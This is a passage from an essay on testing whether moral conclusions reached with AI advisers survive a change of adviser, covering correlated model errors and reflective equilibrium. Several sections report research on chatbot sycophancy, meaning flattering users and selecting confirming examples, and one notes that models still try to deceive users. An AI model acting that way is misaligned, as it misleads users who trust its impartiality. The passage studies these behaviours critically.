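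| Rival explanation | Rerun that could rule it out | What may still explain an unchanged conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A chance reply | The same adviser and question in a new conversation | Any steady habit of that adviser |
| This wording | The same adviser, with the question retold and the policies in reverse order | The adviser's persona or training |
| This persona | The same model without the persona's instructions | The model's training |
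| The adviser agreeing with an opinion he mentioned | The same adviser, without mentioning his opinion | The adviser's own leaning |
| This developer's training | A model from another developer | A tendency that models from different developers share |
| A tendency that chatbots share | A person who has not asked a chatbot about the question | Assumptions common in his society |
| Arguments he remembers from the first adviser | Someone else with the same starting view, who talks only to the second adviser | Differences between the two people |

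A rerun is useful only if it could have come out differently. The models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed their verdicts far more often when the narration changed than after small edits. Surviving a light paraphrase is therefore an easy test, and the committee member should not claim from it that wording made no difference.

Switching to another developer's AI changes several things at once. If the user's conclusion stays the same, that one rerun counts against several rival explanations for it. If the conclusion changes, the user can't tell which difference was responsible without testing smaller changes.

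Coincidental agreement is also likely when the verdict is yes or no. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) imagines weighing herself on scales from several manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. Faulty scales would be very unlikely to agree on that figure by accident. But two advisers that sway people for unrelated reasons could easily lead the committee member to the same one of two policies. Coincidence is less likely if he also reaches the same score for the same reasons.

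A rival explanation that he rules out may still describe a real influence. The first adviser may have pushed him toward drawing lots, although he would have chosen that anyway. The rerun then shows that the push did not decide his conclusion, which is enough for the test.

### When the routes are models

Climate science relies heavily on agreement between models. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg in which a simulation puts equilibrium climate sensitivity (how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled) above 2 °C. Somebody might suspect that this result comes from the large grid boxes into which the simulation divides the atmosphere. If scientists halve the size of the boxes and the result stays the same, the suspicion loses force. Next, somebody might blame the treatment of clouds. Many cloud processes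 are smaller than the boxes, which are typically 50 to 100 km wide, so modellers approximate them with formulas. Winsberg suggests trying a rival formula.

Harris accepts Schupbach's reasoning for Brown's experiments but denies that it works for the cloud formulas. When a person steps on several scales, their weight causes each reading, which explains why the scales agree. The real climate sensitivity does not cause a simulation's output in this way. To explain why two simulations agree, a scientist has to suppose both that the sensitivity is above 2 °C and that the two simulations are suited to detecting this for some reason other than luck.

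But the two cloud formulas contradict each other, and Harris thinks this creates a dilemma. If the difference between them matters to the result, at most one simulation can be right for good reasons, so the scientist's explanation is false. If the difference doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would differ.

Harris illustrates the dilemma with a detective questioning people about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, and the others can only guess or lie. If two people name the same suspect, at least one of them didn't see it happen. In Room B, either everybody saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so asking a second person adds nothing. Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails in both rooms, so it doesn't help a detective who doesn't know which one he is in.

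That last step is doubtful. A detective who is unsure gives some probability to each room. He can take his favoured explanation from Room B, where everyone is a witness, and the rival from Room A, where the first person was guessing, so the two explanations predict different things about what the second person will say. Scientists are often in this position, since they may not know beforehand whether the choice of cloud formula matters. Harris's argument is more convincing when they do know.

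Harris thinks agreement in Room A can still be evidence. If the detective knows that one person there is a witness and has no reason to suspect collusion, each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness is among those who named that suspect. Similarly, agreement among many climate models could matter because at least one of them is probably adequate. For this to work, the models have to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate. Two models that differ only in how they treat clouds may cover more of the real uncertainty than two that differ in many less important ways.

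Agreement between climate models counts as evidence when the models differ in something that could have changed the result and when other evidence supports the assumptions they share. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reports that philosophers generally agree that robustness alone provides no evidence about the world, and that adding models does not help if they all make the same unexamined assumption. Climate models have outside support because much of their physics has passed other tests and scientists can compare their output with measured temperatures.

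Two chatbots that run on the same model with much the same instructions are like the people in Harris's Room B, who were always going to give the same answer. A strict utilitarian adviser and a strict Kantian one are closer to Room A, because their theories cannot both be right. If both recommend drawing lots, the committee member can't explain their agreement by saying that each has found the correct theory. But if he thinks one of the two theories is correct, and each adviser applied its theory properly, he can conclude that lots are fairer without knowing which theory is correct. If he thinks the correct theory may be one that neither adviser considered, their agreement is weaker evidence.

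### Detecting artifacts and tracking truth

If his runs agree, the committee member could conclude either that he would favour drawing lots whichever of these advisers he used, or that drawing lots really is fairer.

The claim about his own conclusion fits Schupbach's account well. His runs are events, and he is asking what caused them. If his values and the facts of the case lead him to favour lots, they do so in every run, much as a person's weight produces the reading on every scale. Harris's criticism of models does not apply, because the test doesn't use the advisers to represent anything. It only checks whether his conclusion changes when the adviser does. On this reading, the test detects artifacts, and it works whether or not there are moral facts.

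The claim that lots are fairer is much harder to support. We can check a scale with an object of known weight, but we cannot measure how fair a lottery is. The nearest substitute is to test an adviser on a case that almost everyone finds clear. An adviser that saw nothing unfair in selling the ventilators to the highest bidder would fail. But passing is weak evidence of good judgment on contested questions, since Russo and colleagues found that models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed. Our verdicts on clear cases are also moral judgments, so they cannot fully replace the observations used to test claims in physics.

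Schupbach's account makes the difficulty more precise. Someone might propose that people favour lotteries because a lottery spares them the blame for choosing who dies, and that every chatbot has picked up this preference from human writing. That explanation predicts agreement across personas, developers and human advisers, but so does the explanation that lotteries really are fairer. No rerun could show which explanation is correct. The committee member would need an argument, for instance about whether wanting to avoid blame is a good reason for a hospital policy.

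Some people think that moral intuitions are a kind of perception, so agreement between people with very different upbringings is some evidence of truth. Agreement between chatbots would add little to that evidence, since they learned from what those people wrote. Others think there are no moral facts for any adviser to track. They can still ask whether drawing lots is the answer the committee member would accept after careful reflection, though that assumes such reflection would settle on one answer.

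Ruling out artifacts can still make the conclusion more likely to be true if he already has some trust in his own judgment. Suppose he thinks his considered views on questions like this are right 70% of the time, while a conclusion that came from the developer's training or something else is right only half the time. Before the rerun with another developer's adviser, the probability that the conclusion came from his considered views was 0.4, so the probability that lots are fairer was 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58%. After the rerun agreed, the first probability rose to 0.72 and the second to 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 64%. The increase depends on the 70%, which no number of reruns can establish. If he trusted his considered views no more than a coin toss, agreement would leave the probability at 50%.

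Learning from disagreement takes fewer assumptions than learning from agreement. If one adviser leads him to say that lots are fairer and another leads him to say that priority is, at least one of the two conclusions is wrong if the question has a right answer. If it has none, he has still learned that his verdict depended on which chatbot he used. Biologists were similarly able to reject the mesosome, a supposed structure in bacteria, without knowing everything inside a bacterium, because they saw that its appearance depended on how they prepared the sample.

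## What agreement is worth when the advisers have common sources

Suppose the committee member has consulted chatbots from three companies, and all three have endorsed his conclusion that drawing lots is fairer. That sounds like three pieces of evidence, but the advisers may have agreed for reasons that have nothing to do with fairness:

- **Overlapping training data.** If the public text that all three models learned from makes lotteries look fairer than they are, it will probably have the same effect on each of them.
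- **Similar tuning for human approval.** Developers adjust their models to give replies that people rate highly. People may like advice that sounds even-handed, and a lottery sounds even-handed.
- **Sycophancy.** This is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. If he has hinted that he prefers lots, three sycophantic advisers will each return his own opinion to him.

Overlapping data and similar tuning make advisers repeat one another, while sycophancy makes them repeat the user.

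### How much three endorsements should count

Suppose he starts with even odds that his conclusion is right. He thinks an adviser would endorse it 70% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. After one endorsement, the probability that he is right is:

```
(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.64
```

If three advisers judge the conclusion independently, the chance that all three endorse it is 0.7³ = 0.343 if he is right and 0.4³ = 0.064 if he is wrong. Their agreement raises the probability that he is right to 0.84.

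Now suppose there is a 60% chance that all three advisers are repeating one verdict from a common source, and a 40% chance that they are independent. The chance of three endorsements is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.343 = 0.557 if he is right, and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.064 = 0.266 if he is wrong.

| What he observes | Chance if he is right | Chance if he is wrong | Probability that he is right |
|---|---|---|---|
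| One endorsement | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Three independent endorsements | 0.343 | 0.064 | 0.84 |
| Three endorsements, with a 60% chance of a common source | 0.557 | 0.266 | 0.68 |
| Three endorsements from advisers that always agree with him | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The common source removes most of the benefit of asking the second and third advisers, and asking more advisers does not restore it. If ten advisers all endorsed the conclusion, and the chance of a common source were still 60%, the probability that the conclusion is right would be 0.64, slightly lower than with three. Ten independent advisers would all endorse even a right conclusion only 3% of the time, so their agreement suggests that they are repeating one verdict.

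The 70% and 40% figures are also assumptions, and no amount of agreement can show that advisers endorse right moral conclusions more often than wrong ones.

### When advisers repeat the user's own view

An adviser that always agrees with the user provides no evidence, because it would have endorsed the opposite conclusion too. Most advisers are probably only partly sycophantic. If each of the three flatters the user half the time and otherwise judges independently, their three endorsements raise the probability that he is right to 0.64, the same as one endorsement from an adviser that never flatters. But if one of them disagrees with him, that is as strong as disagreement from an adviser that never flatters, because flattery never produces disagreement.

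A chatbot can also flatter through its choice of examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a person who updates their beliefs perfectly but wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample. The person tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. Each example makes the person more confident, although the chatbot would also have supplied examples to support a different hypothesis. On average, such people's beliefs get no closer to the truth.

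Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all the numbers were even. In each round they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was. Of those who then got randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one. The comparisons of confidence are less reliable, because 16% of the random group quit before giving a final confidence rating, against 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

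Unlike the puzzle, moral questions may not have a right answer, but an adviser can select moral examples in the same way. If the committee member says he leans toward a lottery, the adviser may describe a hospital where ranking patients caused an outcry and omit one where a lottery did. Three advisers could each give him a different example, and he might mistake the variety for independent support. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a similar model, in which a chatbot sometimes picks whichever response will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, whether or not it is true. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial can become almost certain of something false while reasoning correctly.

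He can test for sycophancy by telling each adviser in one conversation that he favours lots and in another that he favours priority. If an adviser agrees with him both times, he should not count its endorsement. A smaller shift is harder to interpret. Models that moved by only a few percent of the scale when a user stated an opinion in Tennant and colleagues' simulations might have been giving that opinion reasonable weight. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model's shift exceeds what consistent updating on the user's information would justify. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so researchers could use it on moral questions.

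### How much models' errors overlap

The 60% chance of a common source is a made-up figure. To measure how much models depend on one another, researchers use questions with known answers and check whether the models agree when they are wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, they picked the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. One model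 from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user who switched from one to the other would have had little reason to suspect that the two advisers were so similar.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

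Some of that correlation would appear between any two forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong together. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on different questions. The models are also old now, and they were answering questions about the past.

Correlations can be converted into a number of independent advisers. If *n* advisers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then their average is about as precise as that of this many independent ones:

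```
n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

With *r* = 0.77, three models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, but by this formula that is the upper limit for any number of such models.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. In one of their two sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32, both on tasks that involve judging how sentences relate in meaning.

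| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3, from different developers | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general questions | 3, from different developers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety questions | The same 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, smaller models | 5, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
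| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | 32 | Not given | 2.0 to 2.2 |

These figures describe the precision of an average, so they don't directly give the chance that a unanimous panel is wrong, which can be substantial. The nine models were all right on 290 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item.

Adding weaker models can help because they tend to make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent models to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In the 32-model study, replacing some of the most accurate models with less accurate ones made the panel more diverse and more accurate. The committee member could therefore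 gain more from a weaker adviser that makes different mistakes than from another leading one, provided the weaker one understands the question.

Agreement between models can still be strong evidence in some fields. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different developers solve problems separately and took their most common answer. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method picked the right solution from a pool of candidates 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common answer among repeated runs of one model. It worked because the models' wrong answers tended to differ from one another. The models almost never all gave the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, but they did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad test of knowledge.

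When advisers choose between only two policies, any that are wrong will give the same wrong answer, which is another reason to compare their scores and reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Agreement compared with what?

Saying that models agree too much assumes a baseline for how much they should agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the analyst chooses this baseline and that the choice can determine the result. *Monoculture* is their field's term for many systems producing suspiciously similar outputs.

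For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all questions were equally hard and the models answered independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Now suppose that 80 of every 100 questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of those right, while the other 20 are hard, and each model gets only 20% of those right. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree on 86% of questions, even though neither influences the other. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report 18 percentage points of excess agreement, all of which is explained by difficulty.

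Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the two multiple-choice datasets that Kim and colleagues had used. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so the result depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them vanished, because the method treated any question that those models all missed as hard. The correlations reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, trying several, and investigating when the results differ.

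When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the average correlation between leading models barely changed on general questions (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on safety questions. But they measured difficulty by how smaller models performed, so the adjustment may miss questions that are hard mainly for leading models.

The committee member needs to know how likely the advisers are to endorse a wrong conclusion together. The cause hardly matters for that estimate. If the ventilator question misleads most advisers because it is hard, he should discount their agreement as much as if they had all learned the same mistake from the same text. The cause does matter for choosing the next adviser. Someone with different sources would help if the problem is overlapping training, but might also be wrong if the problem is that the question is hard.

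### Testing advisers on questions with known answers

Nobody can count a model's moral errors the way Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, describes a way around this suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, some would give more weight to intuitions and others to simple theories. The developers would then see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and trust its answers to philosophical questions.

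The committee member could try a modest version by asking each of his advisers 30 questions about intensive care whose answers he can look up, such as how accurately doctors' scores have predicted survival. He would learn which advisers are reliable on facts that bear on his decision, and whether they make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each model's accuracy and find shared errors. With 30 questions and a few errors per adviser, he could spot a large overlap in their errors but not estimate a correlation precisely.

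Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail, either because the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics, or because good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. The second problem seems serious. An adviser that gives too much weight to equal chances will not score worse in mathematics or forecasting, because no answer in those fields depends on that weighting. Two advisers with opposite moral premises could therefore earn identical scores.

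He also suggests training several models and trusting them on the subjects where they converge, since models that were getting at the truth should agree. But models that learned from the same text should agree too. As he says, agreement between very different ways of reasoning would be better evidence, though AIs that weigh intuitions differently could all have learned those intuitions from the same human writing.

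His post also proposes having philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they reach conclusions the philosophers accept. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that gives a reason for caution about rewarding good argument. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model, Gemma 4, write eight arguments about each one from each of five ethical perspectives. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments and the model chose consistently, it agreed with them 93% of the time.

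Training made the model more decisive. The share of ambiguous dilemmas in which it changed its verdict when the researchers reversed the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, and the share of its replies that were indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often. But its moral judgment did not improve:

- When researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it took the narrator's side both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.
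- It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.
- It picked the right moral for a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

All three versions that the researchers trained became more consistent without showing better judgment. The researchers used only one small model, and their tests assume that each fable has a single correct moral. Still, if companies train their advisers in similar ways, the advisers could give the committee member verdicts that stay the same however he reorders his question, and he would be wrong to take this consistency for good judgment.

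### Why models might agree about morality

Models could agree because they each discovered something about right and wrong, or because they each learned what people write about them. Two AI safety researchers, Davidad and Gabriel, argue about this in *Dialogue*, an online conversation on whether there is a "natural abstraction of Good". A natural abstraction is a concept that different minds would arrive at separately because it fits the world well. Davidad compares it to the integral in mathematics, which he expects aliens would have discovered too.

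Davidad thinks that leading models grasped such a concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On his account, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then "correct" them by finding more coherent explanations. If so, models from different developers should correct their moral concepts in the same direction, and their agreement would be evidence of truth. He doesn't claim that these models reliably act well, and he accepts that they still often try to deceive users.

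Gabriel thinks that neither people nor models have found any such concept. He says that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, and that it is easier for them to learn how people understand goodness than to learn what is good. He would change his mind if solutions to lasting disputes such as abortion and euthanasia became common knowledge, or if experts recognised that an account of morality cleared up much of the confusion. Davidad replies that people have already made moral progress, for example on the rule of law and animal welfare, and that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. He expects much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas to clear up by 2032.

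The evidence from earlier sections fits Gabriel's account somewhat better. Models match human judgments mainly where people agree, and models from different developers disagree on contested cases, as they would if they had learned from human writing. Davidad could answer that contested cases are harder, and that many of the models in those studies are older than the ones he has in mind.

Spiro found a similar inheritance of errors in forecasting. Before ChatGPT's release, the average errors of human forecasters on the website Metaculus varied across five topics in much the same way as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The resemblance could be chance, since there were only five topics. If it is real, a human adviser who has never used a chatbot might still share some of a chatbot's errors.

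Long conversations with models helped restore Davidad's confidence that the concept exists, but Gabriel objects that such conversations change the person who has them. Someone who spends a thousand hours with a system will start to expect its associations and care about its reactions. Gabriel also suspects that models amplify whatever a user brings to them. If he is right, Davidad's impression that models understand goodness is weak evidence that they do.

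Davidad recommends comparing how different versions of a model, or one version under different instructions, respond to the same context. He also wants some people, especially those of sound moral judgment, to remain uninfluenced by AI models, so that these people can help decide whether to accept the models' proposals.

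## Reflective equilibrium and whether careful reflection has one end point

Davidad expects AI models that reason well to settle on one concept of goodness, and Gabriel doubts they will. The committee member faces a similar question about himself. If careful reflection would always lead him to the same ventilator policy, a slanted adviser could mislead him for a while, but he could correct the error by reflecting longer. If careful reflection could lead him to different policies, the adviser may determine which one he reaches without either of them making a mistake. Philosophers have discussed this mainly as a problem for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together.

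### The method

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

Reflective equilibrium starts from *considered judgments*, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. By this standard, the daughter's view of her promise would be suspect even without a chatbot, because she is exhausted and would gain a great deal from being released from it. Rawls would also leave out hesitant judgments. Critics reply that these can matter. For example, someone with far-right views may feel only a faint pull toward equality, which reflection might have strengthened.

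The person then looks for principles that explain the judgments and extend them to new cases. Suppose the committee member starts with these three:

- A hospital must not give rich patients priority.
- A hospital must not pass over disabled patients because their disability shortens their lives.
- A hospital may choose a 20-year-old over a 90-year-old.

He considers the principle that every patient must have an equal chance of a ventilator. It explains his judgments about wealth and disability but contradicts his judgment about age. He can reject the principle, or accept it and conclude that age should not count.

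To reach a *narrow* equilibrium, the committee member would make only small changes to his starting judgments. Rawls preferred a *wide* equilibrium, which his follower Norman Daniels developed further. To reach one, the committee member would compare many rival principles and the arguments for and against each, and be ready to give up any of his judgments. He might ask which policy he would choose if he did not know which patient he was going to be. He would also check that his principles fit *background theories*, such as those about what a person is or how societies work. Ideally he would consider every principle that his judgments could plausibly fit, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

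Daniels added an *independence constraint*, which requires the background theories to rest on different judgments from those that support the principles. Suppose an adviser defends the equal-chance principle with a theory that doctors should not compare the value of patients' lives, but its only argument for the theory is that ranking patients by wealth or disability seems unfair. The theory then gives the principle no new support, because that sense of unfairness already supported the principle. A long reply from a chatbot can easily contain several such restatements that look like separate reasons.

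Factual beliefs can change principles too. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report an example from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar courts from re-examining a case. Once DNA testing existed, this principle clashed with people's convictions, and lawmakers gave it up. An adviser that gets a fact wrong could similarly lead the committee member to abandon a principle he should have kept.

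### Where the adviser test fits

An AI adviser can supply rival principles, objections and background theories much faster than most people can find them alone. This should help the committee member reach a wider equilibrium, but how wide depends on what the adviser brings up. He can consider everything it offers, adjust his views until they fit together, and still miss an argument that would have changed them.

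The test can be part of reflective equilibrium. A wide equilibrium takes in what psychology has found about how people form moral judgments, so someone who knows that the order of cases affects judgments can compensate for it. Rerunning the reflection with a different adviser gives the committee member similar information about himself. Critics such as Peter Singer complain that absorbing every criticism this way leaves the method nearly empty. The complaint has some force here, since Rawls's description of the method includes no instruction to change advisers.

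In practice, the test supplements the method, which asks people to consider every principle and argument, something no one can do. The committee member has considered only some, and a second adviser will probably show him others.

The test would conflict with reflective equilibrium if the committee member used it as a filter, discarding every judgment that an adviser could shift before he began to reflect. T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender of reflective equilibrium, holds that the method is incompatible with excluding any class of considered judgments in advance. Filtering also has a practical drawback. Folke Tersman similarly proposes setting aside judgments that a person's epistemic equals dispute. Brun and colleagues report his concession that having fewer judgments makes it more likely that several end points will fit them. The committee member could therefore become more dependent on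 his adviser, because he would have fewer judgments of his own with which to resist it.

In a paper published by the Association for Computing Machinery, software engineers turned reflective equilibrium into an automated check on AI suggestions. Checking for fit can't replace testing whether conclusions survive a change of adviser, since a suggestion may fit a person's principles only because an earlier suggestion changed them.

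### A model with two end points

Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of their reflection could affect which one they reached, but he set the question aside. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made it possible to study the question with a computer.

In their model, a simulated person faces a fixed list of statements and a fixed set of arguments connecting them. The statements the person accepts are their *commitments*, and their *theory* is a set of principles that implies some of the statements. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three standards:

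- *Account* is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more statements.
- *Faithfulness* is higher when more of the starting commitments survive.

Each score is 1 − *x*², where *x* depends on the standard:

```
account:        x = (commitments the theory contradicts or fails to imply
                     + 0.3 × implications the person has not accepted)
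                    ÷ number of statements
systematicity:  x = (number of principles − 1) ÷ number of statements implied
faithfulness:   x = starting commitments dropped or reversed
                    ÷ number of statements
```

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The simulated person picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. If two options tie, the program picks one at random.

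The committee member's three judgments and the equal-chance principle are four statements with the same logical structure as a trolley example in Freivogel (2023), *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, so the same arithmetic applies. If he adopts the principle and reverses his judgment about age, one of the four statements departs from his starting view, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94. If he instead keeps his three judgments as three separate principles and rejects the equal-chance principle, three principles imply four statements, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

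| End point | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall, with weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 | Overall, with weights 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle, reverse the judgment about age | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | **0.994** | 0.973 |
| Keep all three judgments, reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | **0.975** |

Keeping all three judgments scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. At both end points, his theory implies exactly what he believes, so he would find no inconsistency. Suppose one adviser tells him that good ethics rests on a few general principles, and another tells him that no theory should override a firm judgment about a case. Both opinions are respectable, and neither is about ventilators. They could still lead him to different conclusions from the same facts and arguments, because they change how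 much weight he gives to each standard.

Beisbart and colleagues note that most writing on reflective equilibrium ignores these trade-offs. The method might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. If people choose their own, it will be hard to say that an adviser who influences the choice has made an error.

Fixing the weights does not guarantee a single end point either. In another of their examples, a simulated person starts with five commitments. One principle explains three of them, and a rival principle explains the other two and one of the first three. The two principles contradict each other but score the same, so the person ends up with one picked at random. In a real conversation, the person might end up with whichever principle a chatbot happens to mention first.

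### How often simulated people diverge

Freivogel used this model to measure how often reflection without an adviser leads to different conclusions. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven statements, and for each set simulated two people with different starting commitments. Of the 26,000 simulated people, 13,621 reached a *full equilibrium*, in which no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. He excluded the rest because he thought critics could not fairly blame the method for imperfect applications of it.

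Of the people who reached a full equilibrium, 77% had only one possible end point. The other 23% could reach more than one from the same commitments, arguments and weights, depending on how ties were broken. Among pairs of people who each had a single end point, only 27% had the same one.

Reflection did bring people closer together, however. It raised the share of pairs whose commitments were logically compatible from 7% to 31%, and the average similarity between two people's commitments from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Freivogel also tried every starting point for 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. He concludes that the method can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

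Someone worried about a single statement has less reason to be reassured. In all 30 sets, every statement was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. Freivogel replies that people who discover such disagreement should reconsider, and that a single starting point almost never led to such wide disagreement (8 of 30,879 runs). But he counted a run only if *every* statement could be either accepted or rejected. The committee member would have a problem even if this were true only of the statement about lotteries.

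The gain in agreement depended heavily on the weights. When Freivogel gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57%. With the weights that favoured the committee member's original judgments, it rose only from 13% to 23%, and average similarity hardly changed. He thinks the preference for simple theories drives the convergence. If so, two advisers that both encourage simple principles might bring their users closer together even if the advisers shared no views about hospitals.

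Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They drew no general conclusions about performance because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of statements. The 77% and 27% figures are therefore not estimates for real people, who also tend to stop well short of full equilibrium.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found less convergence with a different model. Each of their cases is a list of yes/no features, such as whether a patient is young or likely to recover. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. Ten simulated people sort the cases one at a time, using the principle and any intuitions they have. When an intuition conflicts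 with the principle, a person can change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. They never reopen a case they have decided.

Everyone in this model eventually reaches an equilibrium, but when the ten started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different ones on average. Even when they started with the same principle, they usually drifted apart, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They settled on a few equilibria only when they also shared the same way of resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination implausible in real life.

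They also tried intuitions that clustered around one essential feature, as might happen if everyone dimly perceived the same moral truth. This helped only when people had intuitions about roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer.

The assumptions of the two models explain much of the difference:

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter |
|---|---|---|
| What a person considers | All the statements and arguments at once | One case at a time |
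| Changing an earlier judgment | Possible, at a cost to faithfulness | Impossible once the person has decided a case |
| Why one starting point can lead to several end points | Ties between equally good options | The order of cases and the ways of resolving conflicts |
| What counts as agreement | Identical, compatible or similar commitments | The same principle and the same sorting of every case |
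| Contact between people | None | None |

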